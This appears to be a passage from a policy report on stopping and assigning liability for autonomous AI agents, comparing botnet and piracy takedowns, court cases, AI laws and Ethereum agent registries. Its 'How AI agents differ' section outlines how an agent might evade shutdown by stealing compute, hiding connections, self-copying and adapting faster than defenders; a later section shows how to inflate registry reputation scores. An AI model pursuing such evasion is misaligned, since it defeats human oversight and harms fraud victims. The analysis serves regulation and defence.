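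The companies also sued more than 30,000 people who shared music. Before these lawsuits began in 2003, 29 per cent of American internet users told the Pew Research Center that they downloaded music. By the end of that year 14 per cent said so, but the figure rose to 18 per cent a few months later. People may have become less willing to admit to downloading, so the surveys probably overstate the effect of the lawsuits.

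BitTorrent (2001) removed most of the remaining central infrastructure. It splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also sends pieces to others. Since 2005, users' computers have been able to find each other without a central server. People still need websites such as The Pirate Bay to find links. Swedish police seized that site's servers in 2006, but it was back within three days. A court convicted four people connected with the site in 2009, but others kept it running.

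Blocking websites worked only when authorities blocked many at once. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues studied British internet users before and after court-ordered blocks, comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had not. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites or disguised their connections. When internet providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and the use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12 per cent among those affected. Many people gave up because finding a replacement took more effort once several of the obvious alternatives were also blocked.

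Cheap, legal streaming may have reduced music piracy more than any court ruling did. In Norway, the polling company Ipsos estimated that people illegally copied 1.2 billion songs in 2008 and 210 million in 2012, a fall of more than 80 per cent. Music streaming spread quickly over those years, and Norway did not tighten its copyright law until 2013. However, these are survey estimates from one small, rich country, and other things changed too. Film and television piracy has been more persistent, partly because viewers now need several subscriptions to watch everything they want. Muso, a company that measures piracy, counted 216 billion visits to pirate sites worldwide in 2024.

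This history is more useful for predicting what will happen to model weights than to agents. Police can remove a model from well-known websites, and blocking many sites at once might discourage casual users. But someone determined to find a popular file usually can. Good, cheap legal models would reduce demand for illegal copies among people who just want a capable assistant, but not among people who want a model because its safeguards have been removed.

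### Botnets that lost their masters

The hijacked computers in early botnets received commands from one server, which police could seize. In GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011, the infected computers passed commands to each other instead. It stole bank passwords from 500,000 to a million computers, and the FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million.

Each infected computer kept a list of others to contact. If it could not reach any of them, it tried a list of 1,000 web addresses that changed every week, and the criminals could regain control by registering any one of these. In 2014 the FBI, foreign police forces and security researchers attacked both routes. The researchers sent the infected computers false contacts until those computers connected only to the researchers' own machines. American courts ordered the companies that manage web addresses to redirect the backup addresses,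 and police seized servers in several countries.

Six weeks later, the US Department of Justice reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active infected computers, although the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31 per cent. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, stayed in Russia. A new version of the program appeared within weeks, but it infected far fewer computers.

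A small oversight undid an earlier attempt to take over the network. In January 2013, according to a later account in Wired, researchers captured almost all of it but missed a small group of computers that could still reach the criminals' servers. The criminals used those computers to send out an update and regained the rest of the network within about two weeks.

Conficker, a program that began spreading in late 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. It generated 250 web addresses a day, and its creators needed to register only one of them to send orders to the infected computers. Security companies formed a working group and registered the addresses in advance. Conficker's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under the domains of more than 100 countries. The group persuaded most of the organisations that ran those domains to cooperate. Each infected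 computer tried only 500 of the addresses a day, so if the group had missed one, the creators could have used it to reach about 1 per cent of the computers that day.

The creators of the Conficker worm used it briefly in April 2009 to sell fake antivirus software, but mostly lost control of it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found about a million computers still infected and saw no measurable benefit from national clean-up campaigns. Most of those infections disappeared only as people replaced their computers.

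### What stopped, what shrank and what moved

| System | What stopped | What shrank | What moved or survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | Its main websites | Weekly Ethereum transactions, by about 72 per cent | The contracts; some hackers later returned |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Most large, open mines | China's share, from 44 to about 21 per cent by January 2022 | Machines went abroad or into hiding |
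| Napster | The whole service | Music downloading, briefly | Users switched to other networks within months |
| BitTorrent | Individual websites, often briefly | Piracy, when many sites were blocked at once | The protocol and other sites |
| GameOver Zeus | The criminals' control | Infections, by 31 per cent in six weeks | The alleged leader and a smaller new version |
| Conficker | Nearly all of its authors' control | Infections, from millions to about a million in six years | Infected computers that took no orders |

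Decentralised design clearly made systems harder to stop in these cases. Napster stopped completely because its users depended on one index, and nobody has completely stopped BitTorrent or Bitcoin. But the GameOver Zeus takedown shows that a network without a central server can still have weaknesses in how its members find and trust each other.

The authorities also did better when they acted against several routes at once. Users moved to another website when only one was blocked, but some switched to legal alternatives when 53 were blocked. Most of the interventions relied on private companies, such as exchanges, internet providers and domain registries, which cooperated once a court or government had made its position clear.

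These are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Systems that collapsed at the first legal threat attracted less attention, as did those that authorities never noticed.

### How AI agents differ

The Tornado Cash contracts could lose 72 per cent of their traffic and keep running, because Ethereum's validators maintain them and nobody has to pay rent. An agent that rents its machine could not survive a similar loss of income. If it spent $168 a week on computing, as in the earlier example, and earned $400, a 72 per cent fall would cut its earnings to $112, and it could no longer pay for computing once its savings ran out. Pressure that only shrank Tornado Cash could therefore shut down an agent that lives on its earnings, though not one with a large endowment or stolen computing power.

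Removing machines also affects agents differently from Bitcoin miners. When China shut down its mines, the remaining miners earned more. If a government shut down many of the machines that agents rent, the rent on the others would probably rise, and agents that barely covered their costs would fail.

An agent could avoid renting computing power by stealing it, as botnets did. Botnets spread easily because their programs were small and could run on almost any computer. Even a fairly small language model needs far more memory and computing power, so the owner of a hijacked computer is more likely to notice it slow down. The agent could hijack ordinary computers to hide its connections, and look for a few powerful machines to run the model.

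AI agents can also change their behaviour in ways that these older systems could not. The Tornado Cash contracts could not move to new addresses when exchanges blocked the old ones. GameOver Zeus recovered in 2013 because its human operators worked out what had happened and wrote an update. A capable agent might do this by itself in minutes, while defenders were still waiting for a court order. But a program that learns from messages can also be deceived. Spore.fun's agents picked up insults from hostile users. Investigators could pose as customers, suppliers or other copies of an agent, much as the researchers posed as infected computers.

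The largest difference may be that an AI agent keeps all its abilities even if only one copy survives, as long as that copy has a suitable machine, a key and some money. It may also be able to start new copies. By contrast, a mixer with one user provides no privacy, and a botnet reduced to one computer loses most of its power. Running on one machine would limit how much spam or fraud an agent could produce, but a single copy might be enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

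The authorities also had time to learn in the older cases. The researchers who failed against GameOver Zeus in January 2013 succeeded on another attempt 16 months later, though the botnet kept stealing money in the meantime. A failed first attempt may be tolerable if an agent's harm accumulates slowly. But if the agent can copy itself faster than defenders remove it, each month of delay makes the second attempt harder.

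## Whom can the law hold responsible?

A court can punish people, or make them pay, without being able to stop the system they built, as the Tornado Cash cases showed. Victims of the agent that sells fake investments might sue the people who trained its model, altered the model, launched the agent, rented out the computer it runs on, maintained its blockchain, voted as members of an organisation behind it, or made money from it. Each has a different defence, but most cases depend on what the person knew, what they could have done, and whether anyone can find them.

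### Developers and modifiers

The model's developer is usually the easiest of these to find and the furthest from the harm. The main legal theory is product liability, which makes the supplier of a defective product pay for the damage it causes. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Unlike a company that runs a chatbot, the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or correct the model once people have downloaded it. The developer can also argue that someone else's changes caused the harm.

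The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. But the Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not money lost to fraud.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards is closer to the harm. Under the same Directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. Prosecutors could also charge a modifier who knew that a customer wanted to use the altered model for fraud. Many modifiers, though, publish their models under pseudonyms for anyone to download, and know nothing about any particular user.

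### Deployers

A deployer who tells an agent to sell fake investments commits fraud, just as if they had sold them themselves. They are responsible for launching the agent for that purpose even if they can't stop it later.

It is harder to hold a deployer responsible if they only told the agent to earn money and the agent turned to fraud because it paid better. The deployer did not intend the fraud, so victims would probably have to sue for negligence. They would need to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, and that a careful person would have foreseen the danger and taken precautions.

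In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California allowed a negligence claim to proceed over a hack of bZx, a platform for borrowing and trading cryptocurrency. In November 2021 a hacker emailed one of bZx's developers a document containing malicious software and obtained a private key that opened users' funds on two blockchains. Users lost about $55 million, and nineteen of them sued. The defendants argued that bZx was "non-custodial", meaning that users kept control of their own assets. The judge found the distinction meaningless because one developer's key had given the hacker access to everything. He also noted that three earlier hacks had made another one foreseeable.

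A deployer who holds no key to an agent could not lose it to a hacker in this way. Victims would have to argue that launching the agent with no way to control it was itself careless. That argument has some force, because the deployer gave up control by choice, but it is useless if nobody knows who the deployer is.

### Machine owners and network maintainers

Companies that carry or host other people's activity are generally liable only if they know about a crime and continue to help. Hu and Rong compare them to highway authorities, which are not responsible for where drivers go.

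The owner of a rented machine can plead ignorance of what is in its enclave only until someone tells them. If the police identify the machine and explain what it is doing, the owner knows enough to switch it off. Napster lost in court for similar reasons. But *How to Count AIs* warns that businesses may prefer not to know. Checking customers costs money, and a company that never checks is hard to blame for what it didn't discover, so the law would have to require the checks.

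A validator has less control than a machine owner. If it refuses to process the agent's payments, another validator will probably process them seconds later, so a court would struggle to find that any one validator caused a victim's loss. People with special powers over a network, such as the holders of Bittensor's three upgrade keys, would be more promising defendants.

### When the organisation is a crowd

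An agent may belong to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members hold tokens and vote on what it does. Many DAOs have never registered as companies, and some founders expected this to leave regulators with nobody to pursue. In 2021, as bZx's founders prepared to transfer their platform to a DAO, one of them, Kyle Kistner, told users that regulators would find there was "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

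The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading, nevertheless sued the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 a federal court in California ruled against it by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) explains the court's reasoning. American commodities law applies to any "person", including an association, and the court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association. Token holders controlled the keys that governed the platform, so it was not beyond human control. The founders' apparent attempt to avoid regulation by giving the platform away counted against them, because it suggested that the violations would continue.

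The court fined the DAO $643,542 and banned it from trading. According to the CFTC (2023), it also ordered the DAO and the website's hosting and domain-name companies to take the site down, but Baker McKenzie observed that the site was still up five days after the judgment. In a separate order, the CFTC had found the founders liable, as members of the DAO, for its debts. Because nobody contested the case, no judge has tested the CFTC's arguments against a proper defence.

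A DAO did get a defence of sorts in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), decided by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lido pools people's ether, stakes it on their behalf and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on a remote Australian island territory, and the third's whereabouts were apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought Lido tokens, claiming that they were partners in the business.

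A company called Dolphin argued in court that nobody could sue Lido because it was only software. The judge disagreed, finding that Samuels had described an organisation that voted, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees, and that these were "the actions of an entity run by people". Under California law, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't mean to. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole debt from any one of them.

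The judge allowed the claims against three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido or intended to. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it took any part in governance, although it too had bought tokens and Lido had called it a strategic partner. The judge was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed that Samuels's allegations were true and did not decide whether anyone had to pay.

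He also left open who else might be a partner, which could be only the founders or everyone who had ever voted or held a token. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, points out that every Lido token carries a vote, which makes it hard to say who is not a partner. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency fund, said that even posting in a forum might make someone a partner, according to ForkLog. That goes further than the ruling, and his employer was a defendant. Still, the risk gives investors a reason to stay out of governance or to insist that a DAO register. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, suggests that they invest only in DAOs with a recognised legal form, such as a limited liability company in Wyoming or Utah.

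Both rulings depended on finding people who were running something. A DAO that launches agents and votes on their budgets looks much like Lido. People who bought a Spore.fun agent's coin hoping its price would rise were not running a business, so they would probably not count as partners. If an agent really had no employees, voters or key holders, Dolphin's argument that it was only software would be much stronger.

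### Those who profit

Some people benefit from an agent without running it, such as early buyers of its coin or a sponsor who receives part of its income. Courts can sometimes make people return the proceeds of fraud even if they did nothing wrong, particularly if they received the money as a gift. The recipients need not have controlled the agent, but investigators must trace the payments to identifiable people, and someone who paid a fair price in good faith can often keep what they received. Qu and colleagues would go further and hold people liable if they materially helped to deploy a self-sovereign agent or benefited from it, especially if it lacked safeguards that the law required.

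### An altered model and an unknown deployer

Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, someone using a pseudonym removes its safeguards, and an unknown person in another country uses the modified model to sell fake investments to Europeans and Americans. Ordinary criminal law forbids the fraud almost everywhere. The newer AI laws mostly concern those who develop or modify the model.

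The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop a model or system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use a system professionally. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the results. A provider that publishes a general-purpose model under an open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and other businesses, but it still has to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. It loses the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

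Someone who modifies a general-purpose model probably has no provider duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less, as little as a few hours on a small number of chips.

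The unknown deployer is breaking the Act, which prohibits AI systems that use deception to cause significant harm. The open-source exemptions do not cover prohibited uses. Hu and Rong object that these exemptions assume an identifiable provider and don't mention pseudonymous developers or agents that support themselves. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans apps that make fake nude pictures of people, but neither change makes an anonymous deployer easier to find.

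China's proposed export controls could affect the company that published the model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft of 16 October lists 23 AI technologies. In the United States, members of Congress have made three main proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

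| Law or proposal | Whom it addresses | Whom it misses in this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force, with some duties postponed) | Providers and professional deployers, with lighter duties for open-source providers | Most modifiers; in practice, a deployer nobody can identify |
| China's export controls (draft) | Exporters of listed technologies, with simpler licensing for open-source exports | Anyone using technology that is already public, which is exempt |
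| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Developers of frontier models, though without binding federal safety standards | The modifier and the deployer |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model | People who already have a copy |
| SAFE AI Act (US discussion draft) | Developers, who would host government evaluators and be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | The modifier and the deployer; possibly the developer too, if the user intended the harm |

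The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving victims somebody to sue. Its effect on open-weight models would depend on how courts read "unintended", because the deployer intended the fake investments but the developer didn't. A court would also have to decide whether an altered copy is still the developer's model. If it is, American companies might stop publishing weights to avoid the risk. Fraudsters could then use Chinese models, whose developers may have no assets that an American court could reach.

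All these measures are most effective before a model is published. MONITOR's approval requirement or a Chinese export licence could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but neither would help the victims of an agent running on a copy from last year.

### Giving the agent a legal identity

*How to Count AIs* explains why it can be hard to sue anyone over an AI agent's actions. An agent may start seventeen copies of itself, consult another company's model and hire small, cheap agents that no longer exist when the police arrive. Victims need a way to connect the harm to a human, which the article calls "thin" identity. The law may also need to influence the agents themselves, because no owner can supervise every decision. This requires "thick" identity, a way to pick out a stable group of AIs with common goals, so that a penalty reaches the right group.

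The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is meant to supply both. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A human registers the company and discloses that they own it. The register also lists the company's public keys, which let outsiders check its digital signatures.
2. The owner gives a private key to an AI manager, which can then spend the company's money and sign contracts.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.
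4. Banks, sellers and websites check each permission against the register before they deal with an agent.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the company and its owner. Victims can sue the company and take its assets.

Legal liability can affect AIs even if they aren't conscious and don't fear punishment. They need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an AI manager that lets its company lose lawsuits will have less of both. Managers would therefore have a reason to give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and badly run companies would go bankrupt. This assumes that the AIs plan far enough ahead to care about future resources. Liability gives little protection against an agent that could achieve its goal in one catastrophic act and would need no money afterwards.

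The article argues that registration would have to be compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand, and criminals on both sides of a deal would rather stay anonymous. Agents taking economically significant actions would need an A-corp, and businesses that failed to check for one could share liability for the harm.

The article favours limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put into the company. If a company with $20,000 takes $2 million from its victims, they recover one cent in the dollar. Courts can make owners pay the rest if they gave the company far too little money or used it to hide a fraud, but that requires another lawsuit.

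Qu and colleagues consider giving the agent itself a limited legal personality. Victims could then sue it, and courts could fine it or order it to stop, but it would not have human rights. They warn that full personality could let people shift blame onto an agent. They would therefore let courts seize the agent's funds and keep the humans behind it liable as well. Courts could seize coins that an issuer can freeze, but not ether whose only key is in an enclave.

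A bond avoids that problem, because the deployer deposits the money with a bank or court before launch. Compulsory insurance could cover larger losses. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, an insurer would have to charge at least $50,000 a year. An agent that its deployer can stop within an hour should do less damage than one that nobody can stop, so it should cost less to insure. The lower premium could give deployers a financial reason to keep control of their agents.

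Lawmakers could also make people liable simply for launching an agent without a means of stopping it. The Dutch court that convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers reasoned similarly when it said he should have built in a way to act against abuse. Under such a rule, a deployer's inability to obey a shutdown order would be evidence against them instead of an excuse. Remote attestation could help prove the offence. If the agent's code is public, investigators could match it to the enclave's signed fingerprint and check whether it contains a stop command.

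### Someone to sue, but nobody in control

Hu and Rong object that an A-corp's owners may be unable to stop its agents, and the same objection applies equally to bonds and insurance. They compare the owners to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened.

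The comparison is fair to someone who inherits an agent or buys a small share in one. It is less fair to a deployer who knew before launch that there would be no way to stop the agent, because that deployer had complete control then and could have decided not to launch it. Liability can be useful without restoring control over a running agent. If it makes people add a stop command, buy insurance or abandon the project, fewer uncontrollable agents will exist.

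How much harm a liability rule prevents depends on whom it deters. Suppose that in a year ordinary businesses would launch 900 agents without a stop command, each causing $1,000 of damage, and criminals would launch 100, each causing $50,000. The rule deters 80 per cent of the businesses' launches but only 10 per cent of the criminals', because the criminals expect to stay anonymous. It then cuts the number of agents by 73 per cent but the damage by only 21 per cent, from $5.9 million to about $4.7 million.

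The law can affect the remaining criminals only through the businesses they depend on. *How to Count AIs* predicts that unregistered agents will have trouble buying computing power, because a seller that deals with an A-corp can enforce the contract in court. But a seller who takes cryptocurrency in advance would have little need to enforce a contract, and a criminal who runs the agent at home would not need a seller at all. A duty to refuse unregistered agents would put more pressure on hosting companies and exchanges, but it would work only if they could tell an agent from a human customer.

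## Can rules be built into the networks themselves?

Hu and Rong would have the networks' own software refuse unregistered agents, rather than rely on hosting companies and exchanges to do it. Their proposal uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something people could do anyway. For example, drivers can exceed a speed limit, and the police may fine them for it. A constitutive rule defines what counts as an action, as the rules of chess define what counts as a move.

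Suppose a client hires an agent to translate a manual for $100. A regulative rule might forbid the client to pay before somebody has checked the translation, and punish clients who pay early. Under a constitutive rule, the client would lock the $100 in a smart contract that pays out only when a named checker signs an approval. This rule works whatever anyone intends, even if nobody can find the agent's operator and the agent doesn't understand the rule. Hu and Rong compare such rules to a crash barrier, which works on drivers who have never read the traffic laws.

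The drawback is that designers have to get the rule right in advance, because they can't amend an unchangeable contract the way a parliament can amend a bad law. Hu and Rong cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while nobody knows its effects and hard to change once they are clear.

Blockchains already enforce some constitutive rules reliably. Nobody can spend from an account without a valid signature or spend more than it holds, because the ledger contains all the information validators need to check both conditions. The ledger doesn't show whether a translation is accurate or an investment is genuine. A rule about those things has to rely on a report from a person or program, so it is only as reliable as that source.

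### A public register of agents

Two draft standards for Ethereum try to put constitutive rules into practice. Each is an ERC, a proposed common design for smart contracts that developers can adopt or ignore. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, which work roughly as follows in later versions:

1. **Identity.** An owner registers an agent and receives a numbered token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services.
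2. **Reputation.** Customers post scores for the agent, with labels such as "uptime". They can attach proof that they paid for a job.
3. **Validation.** The agent asks an independent validator to check a piece of work. The validator might repeat the job or verify a proof from a secure enclave, and then records a result.

Hu and Rong present this as a response to the accountability gap. An agent that doesn't register cannot build a reputation or appear in the directory, so registering is part of being an agent in that system. Validation would also let outsiders check the results of an agent running in an enclave without looking inside the enclave.

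But the register identifies only a wallet, so a court that wants to punish someone still has no name. The register can, however, create a reputation worth keeping. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that an agent which attracts more jobs is entrusted with more money, so a good record has a cash value. That gives the owner something to lose, but also a reason to fake the record or use it to commit one large fraud.

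The record may not describe the agent a customer is using, either. Owners can sell the token, and the agent's scores go with it. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, an AI developer objected that registration does not tie an agent to a particular language model. An owner could earn good reviews with a careful model and then switch to a cheap or malicious one.

### Payment only on approval

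The second standard, by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, covers payment. The translation job would go through these steps:

1. The client creates the job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The client and the provider (the agent doing the work) agree on a price, and the client locks the $100 in the contract.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished translation.
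4. The evaluator approves the work, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

Developers can add a "hook", an extra contract that runs before or after a step and can block it. A hook might stop a client from hiring any agent whose ERC-8004 score is too low.

Hu and Rong see ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap, because the contract applies its conditions at every step even if no operator can control the agent. They contrast it with Tornado Cash, which had no such conditions. But withholding a payment doesn't stop an agent that has savings or other customers. The agent that sells fake investments wouldn't use the contract, since it asks its victims to send coins straight to its wallet.

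The conditions also protect the client and the provider from each other, but they don't protect outsiders. Suppose a fraudster hires an agent through ERC-8183 to write 10,000 phishing emails. Ethereum's full specification, *ERC-8183*, allows the client to act as evaluator, so the fraudster can approve the emails and the contract will pay the agent, as its designers intended.

A hook could screen clients or providers, but the client chooses the hook. In the specification's sample code, an administrator approves the hooks that clients may use. Clients can always choose no hook, and the administrator has no setting to prevent this. But the administrator can replace the contract's code, so a court that found this person could order them to add a compulsory check. That ordinary power to change the code does more to close the incapacitation gap than the payment conditions do.

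Everything else depends on the evaluator, whose decision is final. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the unchanged contract on a local copy of Ethereum's software, with document tasks that a program could check. They counted payments made before the deadline under three arrangements:

| Who decides | Bad work paid | Good work paid |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator with full discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
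| A program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

Sun and colleagues built these cases to expose failures, so the results don't show that real evaluators would approve all bad work. In the second row, automatic checking ended the wrongful payments, but an evaluator could still deprive an honest provider of its fee by doing nothing until the deadline. The repair in the third row works only for tasks with a right answer that a program can test, which excludes matters of judgement such as whether an advertisement is fraudulent.

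The two standards can also help agents that nobody owns. Hu and Long's speculative design for agents that outlive their owners uses ERC-8004 to give the agent an identity and ERC-8183 to buy its computing and storage. Such an agent benefits from a contract that pays suppliers only on delivery, because it has no human to complain on its behalf.

### The first months of the register

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry made up to 13 May in the identity and reputation registries on all three. They also downloaded the files the entries pointed to, and examined fees and payments. They could not study validation because they found no working validation registry on these blockchains.

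| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers who appear to be coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no reviews left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

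Only about 12,000 of about 173,000 registrations had a valid file that listed a service. The paper's abstract describes these services as "live", but the count covers services that the files declared, so the number that worked may be lower. More than half the Ethereum registrations pointed to no file. Many came from people or platforms that registered agents in bulk, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned 58.5 per cent of Ethereum's agents.

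To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent coins to each reviewer's wallet and grouped wallets with a common source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people can receive their first coins from the same place, such as an exchange. But in the largest groups, wallets also gave long lists of agents the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of reviews came with no evidence of a real transaction, neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

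The contract's own summary of an agent's reputation is a plain average, which makes it easy to manipulate. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one further review can move the average to any target T if its score is:

v = (n + 1)T − nm

Suppose an agent has 99 reviews averaging 40 and its owner wants an average of 90. One review with a score of 5,040 (100 × 90 − 99 × 40) is enough, and the contract accepts far larger scores. If scores were capped at 100, the owner would need 495 perfect reviews, but posting them on Base would cost only about $1.34. The typical agent has so few reviews that one perfect score would lift its average to 90 even with the cap. The contract forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet.

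Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes:

- define a standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide inactive ones from searches;
- fix a unit and a range for each label, so that nobody averages a score out of 5 with a response time;
- replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit each reviewer's influence;
- require evidence of a payment or a completed task, or at least show which reviews have it;
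- make influence expensive, for example through a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose;
- group reviewers by their source of funds or a verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

These changes would make cheap manipulation much harder. A determined owner could still fund each wallet from a different source, or pay for small real jobs to generate the evidence. Deposits would also discourage honest customers with little money. The fourth change would probably help most, because it ties a review to a payment that can be checked on the ledger, although a payment doesn't prove that the work was good.

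The results cover the first three and a half months of a draft, so they are better evidence about this version than about registers in general. Gong cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity. Gong concludes that such registries make particular claims auditable but do not remove the need for trust. Xiong and colleagues, for example, could expose the fake reviewers only because every review was on a public ledger.

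### Could communities govern themselves?

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose a much more ambitious register called ETHOS, which would place every agent in the world in one of four risk tiers. It would ban agents with unacceptable risks, such as those for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, such as medical ones, would face audits and continuous monitoring. Moderate-risk agents would have to tell users that they are AIs and pass privacy and bias checks, while makers of minimal-risk agents would certify their own agents. Smart contracts would monitor compliance. Agents would carry their credentials as non-transferable tokens, which would prevent the trade in reputations that ERC-8004 allows. Decentralised courts would settle disputes, and special legal entities with compulsory insurance would pay for damage.

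ETHOS is an untested plan, and its most important parts need a state to enforce them. A smart contract cannot impose the "severe penalties" that Chaffer and colleagues want for banned agents, or compel an anonymous deployer to buy insurance. Someone who builds a surveillance agent also has no reason to register it in the tier that ETHOS bans.

In *Governing Hyperobjects*, the economist Jason Potts (2025) gives a more philosophical reason for preferring rules made from within. He borrows the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who used it for things so widely spread in time and space that nobody can observe them whole, such as global warming. Potts describes regulation as a kind of control system, in which a regulator stands outside something, measures it, compares the result with a target and makes a correction. He argues that regulating AI this way will fail because AI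 has become too large and too entangled with everything else for anyone to stand outside it. He thinks the people and machines inside might still govern AI through shared rules, many of them written into smart contracts.

Potts concedes that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate as an ordinary object. That weakens much of his argument, because a government doesn't have to regulate AI as a whole to stop a fraudulent agent. His own examples weaken it too. He lists nuclear waste as a hyperobject, yet governments regulate it site by site. His model of a controller is a central bank, which sets interest rates even though it is inside the economy and can observe only part of it. His narrower point, that rules for something that changes quickly need constant feedback from the people who use it, is more persuasive.

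Lozano Paredes, a researcher who accepts the hyperobject argument, looked at how three AI communities govern themselves. The study uses two older bodies of theory. The political economist Elinor Ostrom identified principles common to communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation for generations, including clear membership, rules that suit local conditions, monitoring by members and graduated penalties. The architect Christopher Alexander judged a design by the fit between its form and its context. As Lozano Paredes (2025), in *Governing the Ungovernable*, summarises the cases:

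- **Prime Intellect**, which trained INTELLECT-2, writes rules into smart contracts, checks contributions automatically and lets token holders vote.
- **EleutherAI** began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It has no constitution or formal membership, and relies on shared norms and on doing its research in public, where anyone can spot a mistake.
- **Hugging Face** combines a company's content policies and licences with moderation and documentation by its users.

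Strangers who contribute machines for money need automatic checks, while volunteers who share a purpose can manage with norms. Lozano Paredes concludes that private, decentralised governance can complement state regulation and sometimes replace it, but adds that these communities "aren't solving the governance problem". Lozano Paredes answered "I don't know" when a regulatory scholar asked whether hyperobjects left people with any hope.

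Three well-known communities of willing members are weak evidence about unwilling members. Two of the three also have a company at the centre, which a regulator can contact. Ostrom's principles lose some of their force when the shared resource is a file. A fishing village can punish a cheat by keeping their boat out of the water, but a user whose Hugging Face account is closed keeps every model they downloaded.

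### Who has to be inside?

The same difficulty affects constitutive rules in general, because they bind only those who enter the system. Hu and Rong acknowledge this and warn that agents may move to more permissive blockchains. How much this matters depends on how much income an agent would lose by moving. The agent in an earlier example earned $400 a week and spent $168 on computing, so if a strict network expelled it, it would need to keep at least 42 per cent of its income to break even elsewhere. An agent that speculates with its own money could move easily, but one that gets its income from a network's ordinary users would have to persuade them to send money somewhere unfamiliar.

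Hu and Rong reply that the migration problem is "more tractable" than the one facing ordinary law. Thousands of anonymous deployers may launch agents, but a much smaller group of identifiable people design blockchains, maintain their software and make chips with enclaves. Governments and users can address these builders. ERC-8004's first draft, for example, names its three authors.

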